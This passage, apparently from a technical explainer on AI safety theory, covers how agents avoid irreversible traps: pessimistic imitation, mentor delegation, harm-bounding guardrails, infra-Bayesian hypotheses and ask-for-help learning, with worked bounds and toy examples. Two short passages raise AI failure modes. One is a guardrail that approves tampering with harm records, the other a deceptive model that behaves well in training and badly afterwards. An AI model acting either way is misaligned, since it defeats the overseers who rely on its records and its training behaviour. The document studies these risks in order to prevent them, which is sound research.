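| Road | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Ferry | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| Ice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask the mentor | – | – | – | 0.3 |

Cohen and colleagues describe the switch to a pessimistic imitator as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". If the mentor's true policy is in the top set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the mentor does. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the mentor, and a policy that gives any probability to an action the mentor would never take is infinitely far from both. The chance that the true policy ever drops out of the top set is at most α divided by that policy's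 prior weight.

Sometimes every action would exceed the agent's budget, so an agent with this kind of anchor must be able to decline to act, and ideally it then asks for help. A budget of 10 nats would let the agent guarantee an event that the mentor would cause only once in 22,000 times. With that budget, the repair gives firm protection only against what the mentor would never do, or would do far more rarely than that.

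Cohen, Hutter and Nanda bound how much help the imitator needs on its own. Write θ for its probability of asking at a given step, |A| for the number of possible actions and w for the prior weight of the mentor's true policy. The expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's whole life is at most

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

so the probability of asking goes to zero, although the imitator may never stop asking altogether. To keep the chance of failure at 1 per cent, α must be a hundredth of w, which makes the bound grow with the fourth power of 1/w. For two actions and a w of one in a million, it is about 5 × 10³¹.

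In their toy simulation, the imitator needed far less help. The mentor recommended restaurants to three clients by setting four yes-or-no features, such as whether to require a Michelin star. The imitator had about half a million models of the mentor, including the true one, and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. A client would quit after strong evidence that the recommendations no longer followed the right pattern. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client quit. With equal prior weights, the theorem's bound on the sum would have been about 10⁵⁰. This suggests that the bound is very loose, though a policy made of 12 independent probabilities is much easier to learn than a person's behaviour.

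The imitator also has a guarantee that Cohen and Hutter's agent lacks. That agent could make an accident likely by repeatedly handing control to the mentor at dangerous moments, even if the mentor would rarely have caused the accident alone. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that events sufficiently unlikely under the mentor stay unlikely under the imitator. But with two actions, a w of one in a million, an α of 10⁻⁸ and only 1,000 steps, the bound is informative only for events with a probability under the mentor below roughly e to the power of minus 3.6 trillion, which in practice means events the mentor would never cause.

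On the forum LessWrong, one reader of the paper by Cohen and colleagues objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another suggested that rewards generalise further than behaviour, because a person can recognise a cure for malaria without recognising every step towards it. The objection is strongest for tasks that need a step no mentor would take. An agent could still outperform its mentor by choosing more consistently among things the mentor might do, but Cohen and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman" performance at best.

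### Versions that run on real models

An ensemble of separately trained models could replace the top set. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important hypothesis. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, prove a guarantee for a related method that needs only some of the models to be safe. Their algorithm draws an output from one of k models at random, averages the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, and divides the result by the average of all k probabilities. It accepts the output with probability equal to that ratio, and abstains after R failed attempts.

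With R attempts, the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models, whatever the other models do. If each safe model produces a harmful output once in a million times, the risk with four attempts is at most four in a million. Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. The algorithm never returned an unsafe image, and its abstention rate fell from 37 per cent with one attempt to zero with four. They deliberately made the test easy by using the same model for both safe sources. Independently trained language models may give such different probabilities to any long text that the algorithm would almost always abstain.

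Other researchers have also made the reward itself pessimistic, as Ebtekar and Cohen do. Ebtekar and Cohen cite *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) as evidence that developers can train pessimism into neural networks. In that work, a policy trained on a pessimistic reward model did better without a KL penalty than with one.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalise novelty directly. A small language model writes up to 512 answers to a question, and a reward model picks the best. As the number of answers grows, the reward model more often picks odd ones that it overrates. The researchers therefore train a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers, and subtract the second network's prediction error from the reward model's score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy without the penalty peaked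 at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent with 512 answers. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6 per cent and fell only to 81.1 per cent.

The second network was trained only on answers to GSM8K problems, but the penalty also helped on two other sets of questions. On the less familiar set, BigBench-Hard, accuracy when choosing among 512 answers was 1.7 per cent with the reward model alone, 11.0 per cent with the penalty added, and 22.1 per cent when Yu and colleagues ignored the reward and chose the most typical answer, so the reward model was evidently doing more harm than good. These failures were wrong answers that the network rated as unusual, and the penalty would do little against a harmful answer that it rated as typical.

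## What becomes of the safety guarantees if the truth is missing after all?

Most of the safety guarantees described so far assume that the model class contains the true environment μ. Nobody can check this for a real agent, so it matters what each proof uses the assumption for. Without it, some guarantees fail completely. Others still ensure safety but no longer limit how often the agent asks for help.

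### Where the pessimist's proof uses the truth

Cohen and Hutter show that their pessimistic agent probably never causes an unprecedented event E by its own choice. Their proof requires μ_E, the copy of μ in which E leads to disaster, to stay in the agent's top set. This relies on the weight of μ_E staying a fixed multiple, c_E, of the weight of μ until E happens, and on the weight of μ probably never falling far below its starting value.

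If w(μ) is zero, the multiple c_E = w(μ_E)/w(μ) is undefined. The lower bound on the posterior weight of μ also fails, because the martingale argument behind it tracks 1/w(μ | h), which is infinite from the start. The argument doesn't protect the weight of a false model, which can fall to zero, because it only works for the model that generates the observations. However, any model in the top set that predicts disaster after E still keeps the agent from causing E, even if the model doesn't resemble the real world.

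In the simplest counterexample, the courier's class contains two models of the frozen lake, and the ice is thick in both. The road is worth 0.90 in both models, and the ice is worth 0.92 in one and 0.95 in the other. In reality, a spring has thinned the ice. The worst-case value of the ice is at least 0.92 for every β, so even the most pessimistic courier drives onto it at once.

The guarantee can also fail when the class contains models of the disaster. Suppose the courier notes each morning whether the road is busy, which it is on half of all days. Model A puts the chance at 40 per cent and model B at 70 per cent, so both are wrong. Traffic has no effect on the rewards. Each model has a safe version, in which the ice is worth 0.95, and a disaster version, in which the reward is 0 forever once the van drives onto the ice. A and B start with equal weight. The disaster version has half of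 B's weight but only a millionth of A's.

With β = 0.99, the top set at first includes B's disaster version, so the courier takes the road. After 100 days, 50 of them busy, the odds for A over B are about 800 to 1, as they were for the coin with the same numbers. The safe version of A then has more than 99 per cent of the weight and makes up the whole top set. Evidence about traffic alone has removed B's disaster version, so the courier drives onto the ice. If that version had been true, the theorem would have guaranteed at least a 96 per cent chance that the courier never chose the ice.

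Cohen and Hutter's performance theorem requires more of the truth to be included, since it needs positive weight on both the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Its proof starts from the fact that every model's weight eventually settles. If the truth is missing, the weights may never settle, as with the two equally wrong models of the fair coin, and the top set can then keep changing.

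### Disaster versions in place of the truth

The courier in the traffic example would have stayed off the ice with a 1 − β of one in a million or less. The reason is general, and it does not involve μ. Sort the models into groups whose members make identical predictions until E happens. Evidence can shift weight between groups, but until E happens it cannot change how a group's weight is divided among its members. If a disaster version has at least a share c of every group, the disaster versions together always have at least a share c of the total. The models outside the top set weigh less than 1 − β together, so if

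1 − β ≤ c

the top set always contains at least one disaster version, and one is enough to deter the agent.

Cohen and Hutter do not state this version of their theorem, remarking only that the original extends to any class that contains a disaster version of each of its models. The group argument also requires that the shares not become arbitrarily small, but its guarantee has no probability of failure and does not depend on w(μ). In the earlier example with a 10-bit event and a true environment of weight 2⁻²⁰, the original bound required a 1 − β of about 9 × 10⁻¹². With a share of 2⁻¹⁰ in every group, a 1 − β of about 0.001 would be enough. If the shares shrink in the same way for longer descriptions, an event that takes 1,000 bits to describe would still require a β extremely close to 1.

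Ebtekar and Cohen use a similar idea in the safety proof for their Golden Handcuffs agent, which averages over models that allow a reward of −L. They list w(μ) > 0 among the agent's assumptions, but the safety proof never uses it. The proof relies on the earlier bound, which says that the probability the agent assigns to receiving −L forever is at least proportional to the chance that a random program halts at the present moment. To derive this bound, they pair every program that reproduces the history so far with every program that halts now. The probability of the history appears on both sides of the calculation and cancels.

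The cancellation requires that the history has positive probability, but not that any model is true. On a universal machine, every finite history has positive probability because some program prints it. The safety theorem therefore holds even if no program can simulate the real world.

A model class can contain the true environment μ without containing models that match what the agent has seen but end in disaster, and vice versa. If μ is harmless, a class consisting only of μ contains no such disaster models. A class of only false models can still protect the agent if, for every dangerous event, enough of the weight is on models in which that event ends badly.

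The universal machine provides these versions automatically, but no program can compute its predictions, so a practical substitute would have to provide the versions some other way. Training a network to predict ordinary data does not obviously provide them, because the network can predict all of that data well and still assign almost no probability to a disaster after an action that is absent from it.

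### The cost in requests for help

If the true environment μ is missing from its model class, the Golden Handcuffs agent stays safe but may never become useful. Its performance bound and its limit on deferrals both contain ln(1/w(μ)), where w(μ) is the prior weight on μ, and this term grows without limit as w(μ) approaches zero. The term appears because the mixture ξ assigns every history at least w(μ) times its true probability, so the log-likelihood under μ exceeds that under ξ by at most ln(1/w(μ)).

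If μ is missing, that advantage can keep growing. Suppose the closest model ν has a KL divergence of d from the truth at each step. After T steps, the average advantage is at most ln(1/w(ν)) + d·T. Putting this into Ebtekar and Cohen's proof gives a limit on deferrals that grows, in the long run, by

L·d / (1 − γ)

at each step. With L = 10⁶ and γ = 0.99, this is less than one deferral per step only if d is below 10⁻⁸. The courier's better traffic model has a d of 0.02, so the limit would allow two million deferrals per step, which is no limit at all. The agent might defer far less than this, but the theorem no longer rules out that it defers forever.

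Some missing truths weaken the guarantees much less. If the only thing missing is a coin's exact bias, because the bias is an incomputable number, the universal mixture still contains a forecaster that learns the bias from the flips. The truth's advantage then grows only with the logarithm of T, and so does the limit on deferrals. The guarantees weaken severely when the whole class shares a mistake that more data cannot correct.

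### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy proves a regret bound that counts losses from traps, but for a much smaller class. The class has N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. The numbers of states and actions are finite, and the rewards in each state are known. Every hypothesis describes an advisor that is ε-sane in that hypothesis's environment, which means that the advisor never takes an action that enters a trap, and that in every state there is a long-run optimal action that it takes with probability above ε.

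The agent starts with equal weights on its hypotheses and divides time into intervals of T steps. For each interval, it draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would have some chance of taking the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe under all of them, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates the step to the advisor and learns from what the advisor does.

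It also discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η. Without this rule, a hypothesis with a tiny weight could block an action indefinitely, and the agent could not take even a very small risk. The rule also makes delegation informative. When the agent delegates because some hypothesis rules out the action it wanted, at least η of the weight is on hypotheses where the advisor never takes that action, and at least η is on a hypothesis where the advisor takes it with probability above ε. Watching the advisor helps the agent tell these hypotheses apart. Since N equally likely hypotheses contain only ln N nats of uncertainty, the expected number of delegations is at most proportional to ln N/(ηε), for ε below one over the number of actions.

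The threshold can discard the truth. If the truth is equally likely to be any of the N hypotheses, a hypothesis with a posterior weight below η is true with a probability below η. The algorithm can discard hypotheses on at most N − 1 occasions before none is left, so the chance that it ever discards the true one is at most η(N − 1). The first term of the regret bound pays for this:

average regret ≤ C · [ ηN + t/T + √((1−γ)·T·ln N/η) + (1−γ)·T·ln N/η² · (1/ε + |A|) ]

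C is a constant that Kosoy does not specify, t measures how bad a recoverable mistake can be, and |A| is the number of actions. The regret lies between 0 and 1. A smaller η makes the agent less likely to discard the true hypothesis, but raises the last two terms, because the agent delegates more and learns more slowly. With 10 hypotheses and an η of 0.001, the risk of discarding the true hypothesis is at most 0.9 per cent.

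With the best choice of η and T, the regret shrinks in proportion to (1−γ)^(1/4), so it vanishes as the agent plans further ahead, but slowly. With 10 hypotheses, two actions, an ε of 0.1 and a t of 1, the bound for the worst hypothesis falls below 0.1 only when the planning horizon, 1/(1−γ), exceeds about 5 × 10¹¹ steps, even if C is only 1.

These guarantees assume that the truth is one of the N initial hypotheses. The courier's traffic problem shows what can happen if it isn't. Suppose that under one hypothesis, the ice is deadly, the advisor never drives on it, and the road is busy on 70 per cent of days. Under the other, the ice is safe, the advisor uses it one time in a hundred, and the road is busy on 40 per cent of days. The first hypothesis is right about everything except the traffic, because the road is actually busy on 50 per cent of days.

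At first the courier delegates whenever it wants to cross the ice. Each time the advisor takes the road, the odds for the hypothesis in which the ice is safe fall by 1 per cent. After 100 such days, half of them busy, the traffic data alone would have raised those odds to 800 to 1, but the advisor's behaviour reduces them to about 290 to 1. With an η of 0.01, the algorithm has by then discarded the hypothesis that was right about the ice, so the courier crosses without asking.

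An algorithm that has discarded the truth can sometimes detect it. If something happens that every remaining hypothesis gave probability zero, the algorithm has to divide by zero, which cannot happen while the true hypothesis remains. Kosoy allows the algorithm to do anything then, such as going back to equal weights. A designer worried about missing hypotheses could make it delegate from then on. But the courier would get no such warning, since both hypotheses allow for busy and quiet days.

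### A 99 per cent chance of return

Kosoy's first bound is an average over the hypotheses, so it can look good even when loss is certain under one of them. A safety criterion that Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel proposed in 2012 has the same problem. They call an exploration plan safe if the agent's probability of being able to return to its starting point, averaged over its beliefs about how the world works, is at least some chosen value. One of their test problems was exploring Martian terrain.

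Suppose a rover is about to drive down into a crater, and the rule requires a 95 per cent chance of return. The rover gives a weight of 0.99 to firm ground, from which it can always climb back, and 0.01 to loose sand, from which it never can. Its believed chance of return is

0.99 · 1 + 0.01 · 0 = 0.99

so the rule approves the descent. If the ground is sand, the true chance of return is zero.

The criterion still holds on its own terms, because if the beliefs are well calibrated, a rover will return from 99 of 100 such descents. But the average is the same whether the risks are separate or shared. If the same team sends 100 rovers into craters with the same kind of ground, it will probably lose none, but has a 1 per cent chance of losing them all.

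A stricter rule requiring a 99.5 per cent chance of return would stop this descent, but only if the rover's models include sand. If they include only firm ground, the rover calculates a 100 per cent chance of return and passes any threshold the team could set.

### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues replace the average with the highest estimate of harm among plausible theories. They select these theories with the same rule as the pessimistic imitator, using posterior weight and a threshold α. A guardrail blocks an action if its probability of harm is above a limit under any theory in this set. As with the imitator, the chance that the true theory ever drops out of the set is at most α divided by that theory's prior weight. While the true theory stays in, the highest estimate in the set is never below the true probability of harm. The data need not be independent, but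 the true theory must have positive prior weight.

For independent data, Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule that doesn't require choosing α. It multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm the theory predicts, then selects the theory with the highest product. After enough data, that theory's estimate is at least the true probability of harm, though the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

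They note that if the truth is missing, the posterior concentrates instead on the theories closest to it in KL divergence. The result about where the weight goes then still holds in a modified form, but the bound on harm does not, because the closest theory may underestimate the harm. In the harbour clerk's case, the odds after a thousand days were about two million to one for the model that put sinkings at one day in a million, over the one with the true rate of one in a thousand. Multiplying each model's posterior weight by its probability of a sinking gives about 10⁻⁶ for the first and 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the second, so the simpler rule picks the first and underestimates the danger by a factor of a thousand.

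The rule with α does better for a while. An α of 10⁻⁷ still keeps the more pessimistic model in the set after a thousand days, but after another thousand typical days the odds against it reach about four trillion to one, and it drops out. Any fixed α eventually fails this way, whereas a true theory would probably have stayed in the set forever.

Bengio and colleagues found that α was hard to set in their simulated slot machine with exploding arms, even though the model class contained the true theory. With 1,024 equally likely reward patterns, a 95 per cent guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agents rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, they often died. Values in between gave results similar to a guardrail that averages over the posterior. The experiment shows that the guarantee reduces reward,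 but it did not test a model class that lacks the true theory.

A theory can also be missing without any of the others making a bad prediction. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about whether harm occurs with one about whether somebody records it, which make the same predictions as long as the recording works. If the class contains only the theory about records, the guardrail may approve tampering with the records, and no earlier data would have shown that a theory was missing. If the class contains both theories and α is small enough, both stay in the set. The guardrail can then block the first attempt at tampering if the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful.

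### Is realizability the main weakness?

Researchers disagree about how much of the difficulty comes from assuming realizability. In one forum exchange, a researcher proposing a Bayesian training method argued that a model trained on environments drawn from a prior could not behave well in training and badly afterwards if the real environment was also drawn from that prior, because the model could not tell the two situations apart. A critic replied that it was probably impossible to keep a competitive model from telling them apart. The researcher answered that this was really an objection to realizability, and that the critic should accept realizability as the proposal's main weakness.

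The critic had taken realizability to mean only that the truth has some positive prior weight. That would not be enough, because a deceptive model with a higher prior weight could fit the training data equally well. The author explained that Bayesian guarantees weaken as the truth's prior weight shrinks, so the assumption is in effect that the truth is drawn from the prior. The critic agreed that the difficulty lay in realizability defined this way, but seriously doubted that the assumption would hold in practice.

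The proofs above support the stronger reading. A w(μ) of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ satisfies Cohen and Hutter's assumption but makes their bound vacuous for any β a designer is likely to choose. Kosoy's average regret is defined with the truth as a random draw from the list. Ebtekar and Cohen's safety theorem, however, does not assume realizability, and its main weaknesses are that no program can compute the agent and that complicated dangers require an enormous L.

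### Models that are wrong in the safe direction

Engineers often avoid prior weights by working with sets of possible outcomes. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, a model assigns a set of possible next states to each state and action. A feasible zone is a collection of state–action pairs in which every state is safe and every next state the model allows also has a permitted action. If the true next state is always in the model's set, an agent that starts in the zone and takes only permitted actions never has to leave it.

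The condition mentioned at the beginning, that the model's worst case is at least as bad as what the real system does, is weaker than requiring the model's set to contain the truth. Suppose a model predicts that a van will stop in 12 to 20 metres, and there is a barrier 25 metres ahead. If the van stops in 9 metres, the truth is outside the model's set, but the van is safe. If it needs 27 metres, it hits the barrier.

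A wrong model can be good enough if it overestimates danger, but somebody has to know which errors do that. If there is a railway crossing 9 metres ahead instead of a barrier further on, a van whose brakes are better than the model assumes will stop on the tracks. The disaster versions in Cohen and Hutter's proof don't require this knowledge, because in them every new event is a possible disaster, even if it is harmless.

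An agent has to narrow its sets to explore further, and this can remove the truth, just as Kosoy's threshold can. The paper proves that data from inside the largest feasible zone can't enlarge it without some assumption of continuity, such as a limit on how fast outcomes change with the state or action. On classic control tasks, its method enlarged the zone without violating any safety constraint.

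The guarantee depends on that limit being right. Suppose a van takes 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, and its designer assumes at most 2 extra metres for each additional metre per second. According to the model, the van needs at most 20 metres to stop from 15 metres per second. But braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the van needs 22.5 metres. If there is a barrier 21 metres ahead, the van crashes while taking an action that was safe according to its model.

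## Can an agent avoid traps without a prior that contains the truth?

A range of stopping distances, with no probabilities inside the range, is a simple example of an infra-Bayesian hypothesis. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (the pen name of Alexander Appel) and Vanessa Kosoy, presented infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as a solution to misspecified priors. An infra-Bayesian agent still needs a true hypothesis, but the hypothesis can leave most of the world unspecified, which makes a true one much easier to find. Benjamin Plaut and several co-workers instead use agents that have no models of the world. These agents rely on a mentor and on the assumption that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

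### Good inside the class, bad outside it

An agent can do very well in every environment in its model class and still fail in one just outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two actions, A, which incurs a loss, and B, which doesn't. At each step the agent also sees a 0 or a 1, which doesn't affect the loss. Its policy is to take A as long as the digits strictly alternate, and to switch permanently to B once they don't. If the class contains only environments where each digit depends on nothing but the current action, the pattern soon breaks, and the agent takes A fewer than three times on average. But in an environment outside the class where the digits always alternate, the agent incurs a loss at every step.

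That policy is contrived, as the essay acknowledges, but a policy that is optimal under the agent's prior can fail too. In another example from the essay, the agent sees signals in Morse code that promise a large reward if it keeps taking the action that reduces its reward until a certain step. No large reward comes, and the next signals contain an apology and a later date. If the prior gives enough weight to worlds where such promises are true, and very little to any other explanation of the signals, the agent keeps taking that action for a substantial share of its life, even though none of its hypotheses contains a trap.

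### Hypotheses that leave things open

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis assigns each action a set of probability distributions over what may follow. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which distribution in the set is correct, meaning that it assigns them no probabilities. It values each policy at its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, and picks the policy with the highest value. The hypothesis is true if the real environment's distribution is always in the set.

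A hypothesis that allows a set of sequences can be true even if no single program generates the actual sequence. Suppose every second digit of a sequence is 1 and the digits in between follow no computable pattern. No program can generate the whole sequence, so even the universal prior has no exact model of it. But the hypothesis "every second digit is 1, and the others may be anything" is true and can be stated in one line. A program can check this rule even though it can't generate the other digits.

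The courier example shows why this is useful. Each of the courier's models was wrong about how often the road was busy, and the traffic data eliminated the model that was right about the ice. Suppose the two hypotheses had instead been "the ice is safe, and traffic may do anything" and "the ice is deadly, and traffic may do anything". Traffic data could then never have favoured one over the other. Someone would still have had to realise that traffic should be left open.

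### A bet against a good predictor

A betting game illustrates the theory. It has two yes-or-no questions, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. A bookmaker picks one question, and a gambler may bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. The bookmaker knows both answers and can predict how the gambler would bet on each question.

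A Bayesian gambler assumes that the bet cannot change the answer. Let q be the probability that the gambler gives to the likelier answer after hearing the question. Betting on that answer then seems to be worth

1.10·q − (1 − q) = 2.1·q − 1

dollars, which is at least 5 cents because q is at least one half. The gambler therefore always bets, whatever the prior says about how the bookmaker picks questions. But the gambler would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and in all other cases the bookmaker can pick a question that the gambler will get wrong. The average result is

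¼ · 1.10 − ¾ · 1 = −0.475

or a loss of about 48 cents per round. A model that predicted this would have to include the bookmaker's model of the gambler, which is the difficulty that agents face when they try to model one another.

An infra-Bayesian gambler can use the set of all distributions in which the two answers are fair and independent and the bookmaker picks the question in any way. For every plan of bets, some distribution in this set gives the loss of 48 cents. Refusing to bet gives 0 under all of them, so the gambler refuses. The argument assumes that the bookmaker can predict any random device the gambler might use. If the gambler could bet by tossing a coin that nobody could predict, they would be right half the time whatever the question and make 5 cents per round.

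### Keeping to a plan

Planning for the worst case creates a problem when new evidence arrives. Suppose a courier will choose between the ferry and the road on a wet morning, and has nothing to choose on a dry one. The hypothesis contains two distributions, and both give a wet morning a probability of one half:

| | Reward if dry | Wet, by ferry | Wet, by road |
|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
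| Second distribution | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The night before, a plan to take the ferry is worth 0.5 under the first distribution and 0.7 under the second, so its worst case is 0.5. A plan to take the road is worth 0.3 and 0.8, so its worst case is 0.3, and the courier plans to take the ferry. But if it rains and the courier then ignores what would have happened in dry weather, the worst case is 0.4 for the ferry and 0.6 for the road, so the courier abandons the plan and takes the road.

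The infra-Bayesian update prevents this. As Aryal and colleagues explain, each distribution keeps a record of the value of the branches that did not happen. The agent scores an action as

λ · E[reward] + b

where λ is the probability that the distribution gave to what did happen, and b is the expected reward from what did not. On the wet morning λ is 0.5 for both distributions, and b is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The ferry then scores 0.5 and 0.7 and the road 0.3 and 0.8, exactly as on the night before, so the courier takes the ferry. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

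### What the regret bound promises

An agent usually does not know which set is the right one. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that has a class of such hypotheses and has to learn which of them hold. In each of T rounds it picks an action and receives an observation, from which it calculates a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis K assigns a set K(a) of distributions to each action a. The environment may choose any distribution in K(a), may choose differently each time, and may take the agent's past behaviour into account. If K is true, the regret is

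T · max over a of [ min over P in K(a) of E_P[r] ] − E[ r₁ + … + r_T ]

The agent's reward is therefore compared with what the best action guarantees under K, which may be much less than the best action would actually have earned. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret for all of them earns, on average, about the highest reward that any true hypothesis guarantees. A vague hypothesis is more likely to be true but guarantees less, and the hypothesis that anything may happen is always true but guarantees nothing.

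Their learning method imitates a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some starting wealth, and the market's odds are the agent's forecast. The bettor for a true hypothesis makes a steady profit whenever the odds fall outside that hypothesis's set. The algorithm chooses the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can hold more than that total, which limits how far the odds can stray over time. With N hypotheses, the squared distances between the forecast and the true set (scaled so that each is at most 1) add up to at most ln(2N/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ. For a thousand hypotheses and a δ of 1 per cent, that is about 12, however many rounds the agent plays. The corresponding limit for a Bayesian agent whose models are all slightly wrong grew with every step.

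The resulting regret grows roughly as the square root of T. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) had already proved a bound of this order for a kind of slot-machine problem, and left open how to extend it to reinforcement learning. Appel and Kosoy reduce its dependence on the dimension Z of the hypothesis class from Z² to Z, and add a bound for reinforcement learning in episodes. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, the regret is of the order of

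√(H²·S³·A·T)

apart from logarithms. With five states, two actions and ten steps per episode, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall drops below 0.1 per episode after about 2.5 million episodes. Appel and Kosoy do not offer an efficient algorithm.

### Traps inside and outside the set

The bound does not protect an agent from irreversible states, because every episode begins again from the same state.

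The environment may still react to the agent's history, so one early action could permanently lower later rewards. Suppose the road pays 0.9 a day until the courier first drives onto the ice, and 0.2 a day afterwards. A hypothesis that guarantees at least 0.2 a day from the road, and guarantees no more than that from any other choice, is true throughout. A courier who drives onto the ice on the first day has almost no regret, because the bound compares the courier's reward with 0.2. If the road paid nothing after the crossing, the hypothesis would be false and the bound would not apply. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls traps a separate problem that the theory does not try to solve, and describes the guarantees so far as "pretty weak".

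Worst-case planning can still keep an agent out of a trap, but only if its sets contain the trap, as they did in the trap bandit. Widening every set doesn't help, because if anything may happen after any action, every action has the same worst case and the agent has no reason to prefer the road. The sets have to be wide where the danger is and narrow elsewhere. Cohen and Hutter's agent achieves something like this by imagining disaster only after events that have not happened yet, but infra-Bayesianism alone has no such rule.

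Wide sets also reduce an agent's reward in benign environments. In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, the first of two arms gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets both probabilities in each round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, and does not switch even if the first arm keeps giving more. This is sensible if an adversary would lower the first arm's probability once the agent switched. But if the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 in every round, the agent forgoes an average of 0.3 per round for as long as it plays. Its regret is still zero when measured against the guaranteed 0.4. Aryal and colleagues also point out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted probabilities would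 pull the second arm too, so the experiment mainly shows how much a Bayesian's choice can depend on the prior.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut and colleagues avoid models of the world altogether. Their agent meets a series of situations x₁, x₂, …, and in each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff p(x, a) is the chance that action a in situation x does not cause a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of the payoffs. A risk of one in a thousand per step leaves only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand steps, so a low average risk is not enough. The regret is

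Π p(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − Π p(xₜ, aₜ)

where m(xₜ) is the mentor's action and aₜ the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want this total to go to zero as T grows, while the number of questions grows more slowly than T. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened and not how probable it was.

To learn anything about situations in which it has not asked, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalisation:

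| p(x, m(x)) − p(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two situations and L is a constant. In words, if x and x′ are close, the agent takes on little extra risk by doing in x what the mentor did in x′.

This assumption is not enough by itself. In the counterexample, each situation is a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe. The other carries a risk that is greatest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at both ends, so the safe action can change between sections without a jump in risk. Seeing the mentor act in one section reveals nothing about any other. With a million steps, a thousand questions, 10,000 sections and an L of 1, the wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. But the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it takes the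 wrong action on about 450,000 steps. Its chance of surviving them all is less than one in 70,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent whose number of questions grows more slowly than T, there is a problem like this in which the agent's regret approaches 1, the largest possible value, even if it knows L and all the situations in advance.

### When asking is enough

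The counterexample works because the mentor might follow any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ policies. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the agent knows a simpler class that contains the mentor's policy.

The theorem uses two measures of simplicity. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of situations for which its rules can produce every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "cross if the ice is at least θ centimetres thick" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule crosses on the thinner of two sheets of ice and refuses the thicker. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. It is infinite for the same rules, since the adversary can always present ice halfway between the thinnest that the mentor is known to cross and the thickest that the mentor is known to refuse. The theorem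 requires either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension together with situations that are not too concentrated, which prevents an adversary from choosing situations exactly at the border.

The algorithm keeps weights on a finite set of policies that approximates the class. It occasionally asks the mentor at random and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the answers, which limits how often it proposes the wrong action. Before it acts, it also finds the most similar situation in which it saw the mentor take the proposed action, and asks if that situation is too different from the current one. This limits the harm any one mistake can do. Together, the two methods bring the total regret and the rate of asking to zero as T grows.

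The weights resemble a prior over what the mentor might do, rather than over how the world works. Such a prior can be far easier to get right. For example, a mentor's rule for crossing ice may be short even if a description of the lake's physics would be long.

### From survival to reward

An agent that only has to survive could do nothing useful. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to an agent that also collects rewards, in a world with infinitely many states where some moves are permanent and nobody resets anything. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and then goes their own way. If the mentor's first step leads to heaven and the agent's leads to hell, the agent's regret is T − 1. It is therefore a measure that counts what an agent loses by falling into a trap. (Kosoy's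 delegation algorithm also has a bound of this kind, but for finitely many states and hypotheses.)

The proof splits the regret into what the agent loses by acting worse than the mentor would in the same states and what it loses because its earlier actions led it to worse states. Plaut and colleagues apply the survival result to the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which limits the total damage the agent's mistakes can do. If that total is at most R, the regret is at most (T + 1)·R, since a mistake can spoil at most the whole run. R shrinks toward zero as T grows, so the loss per step does too.

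If n numbers describe a state, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

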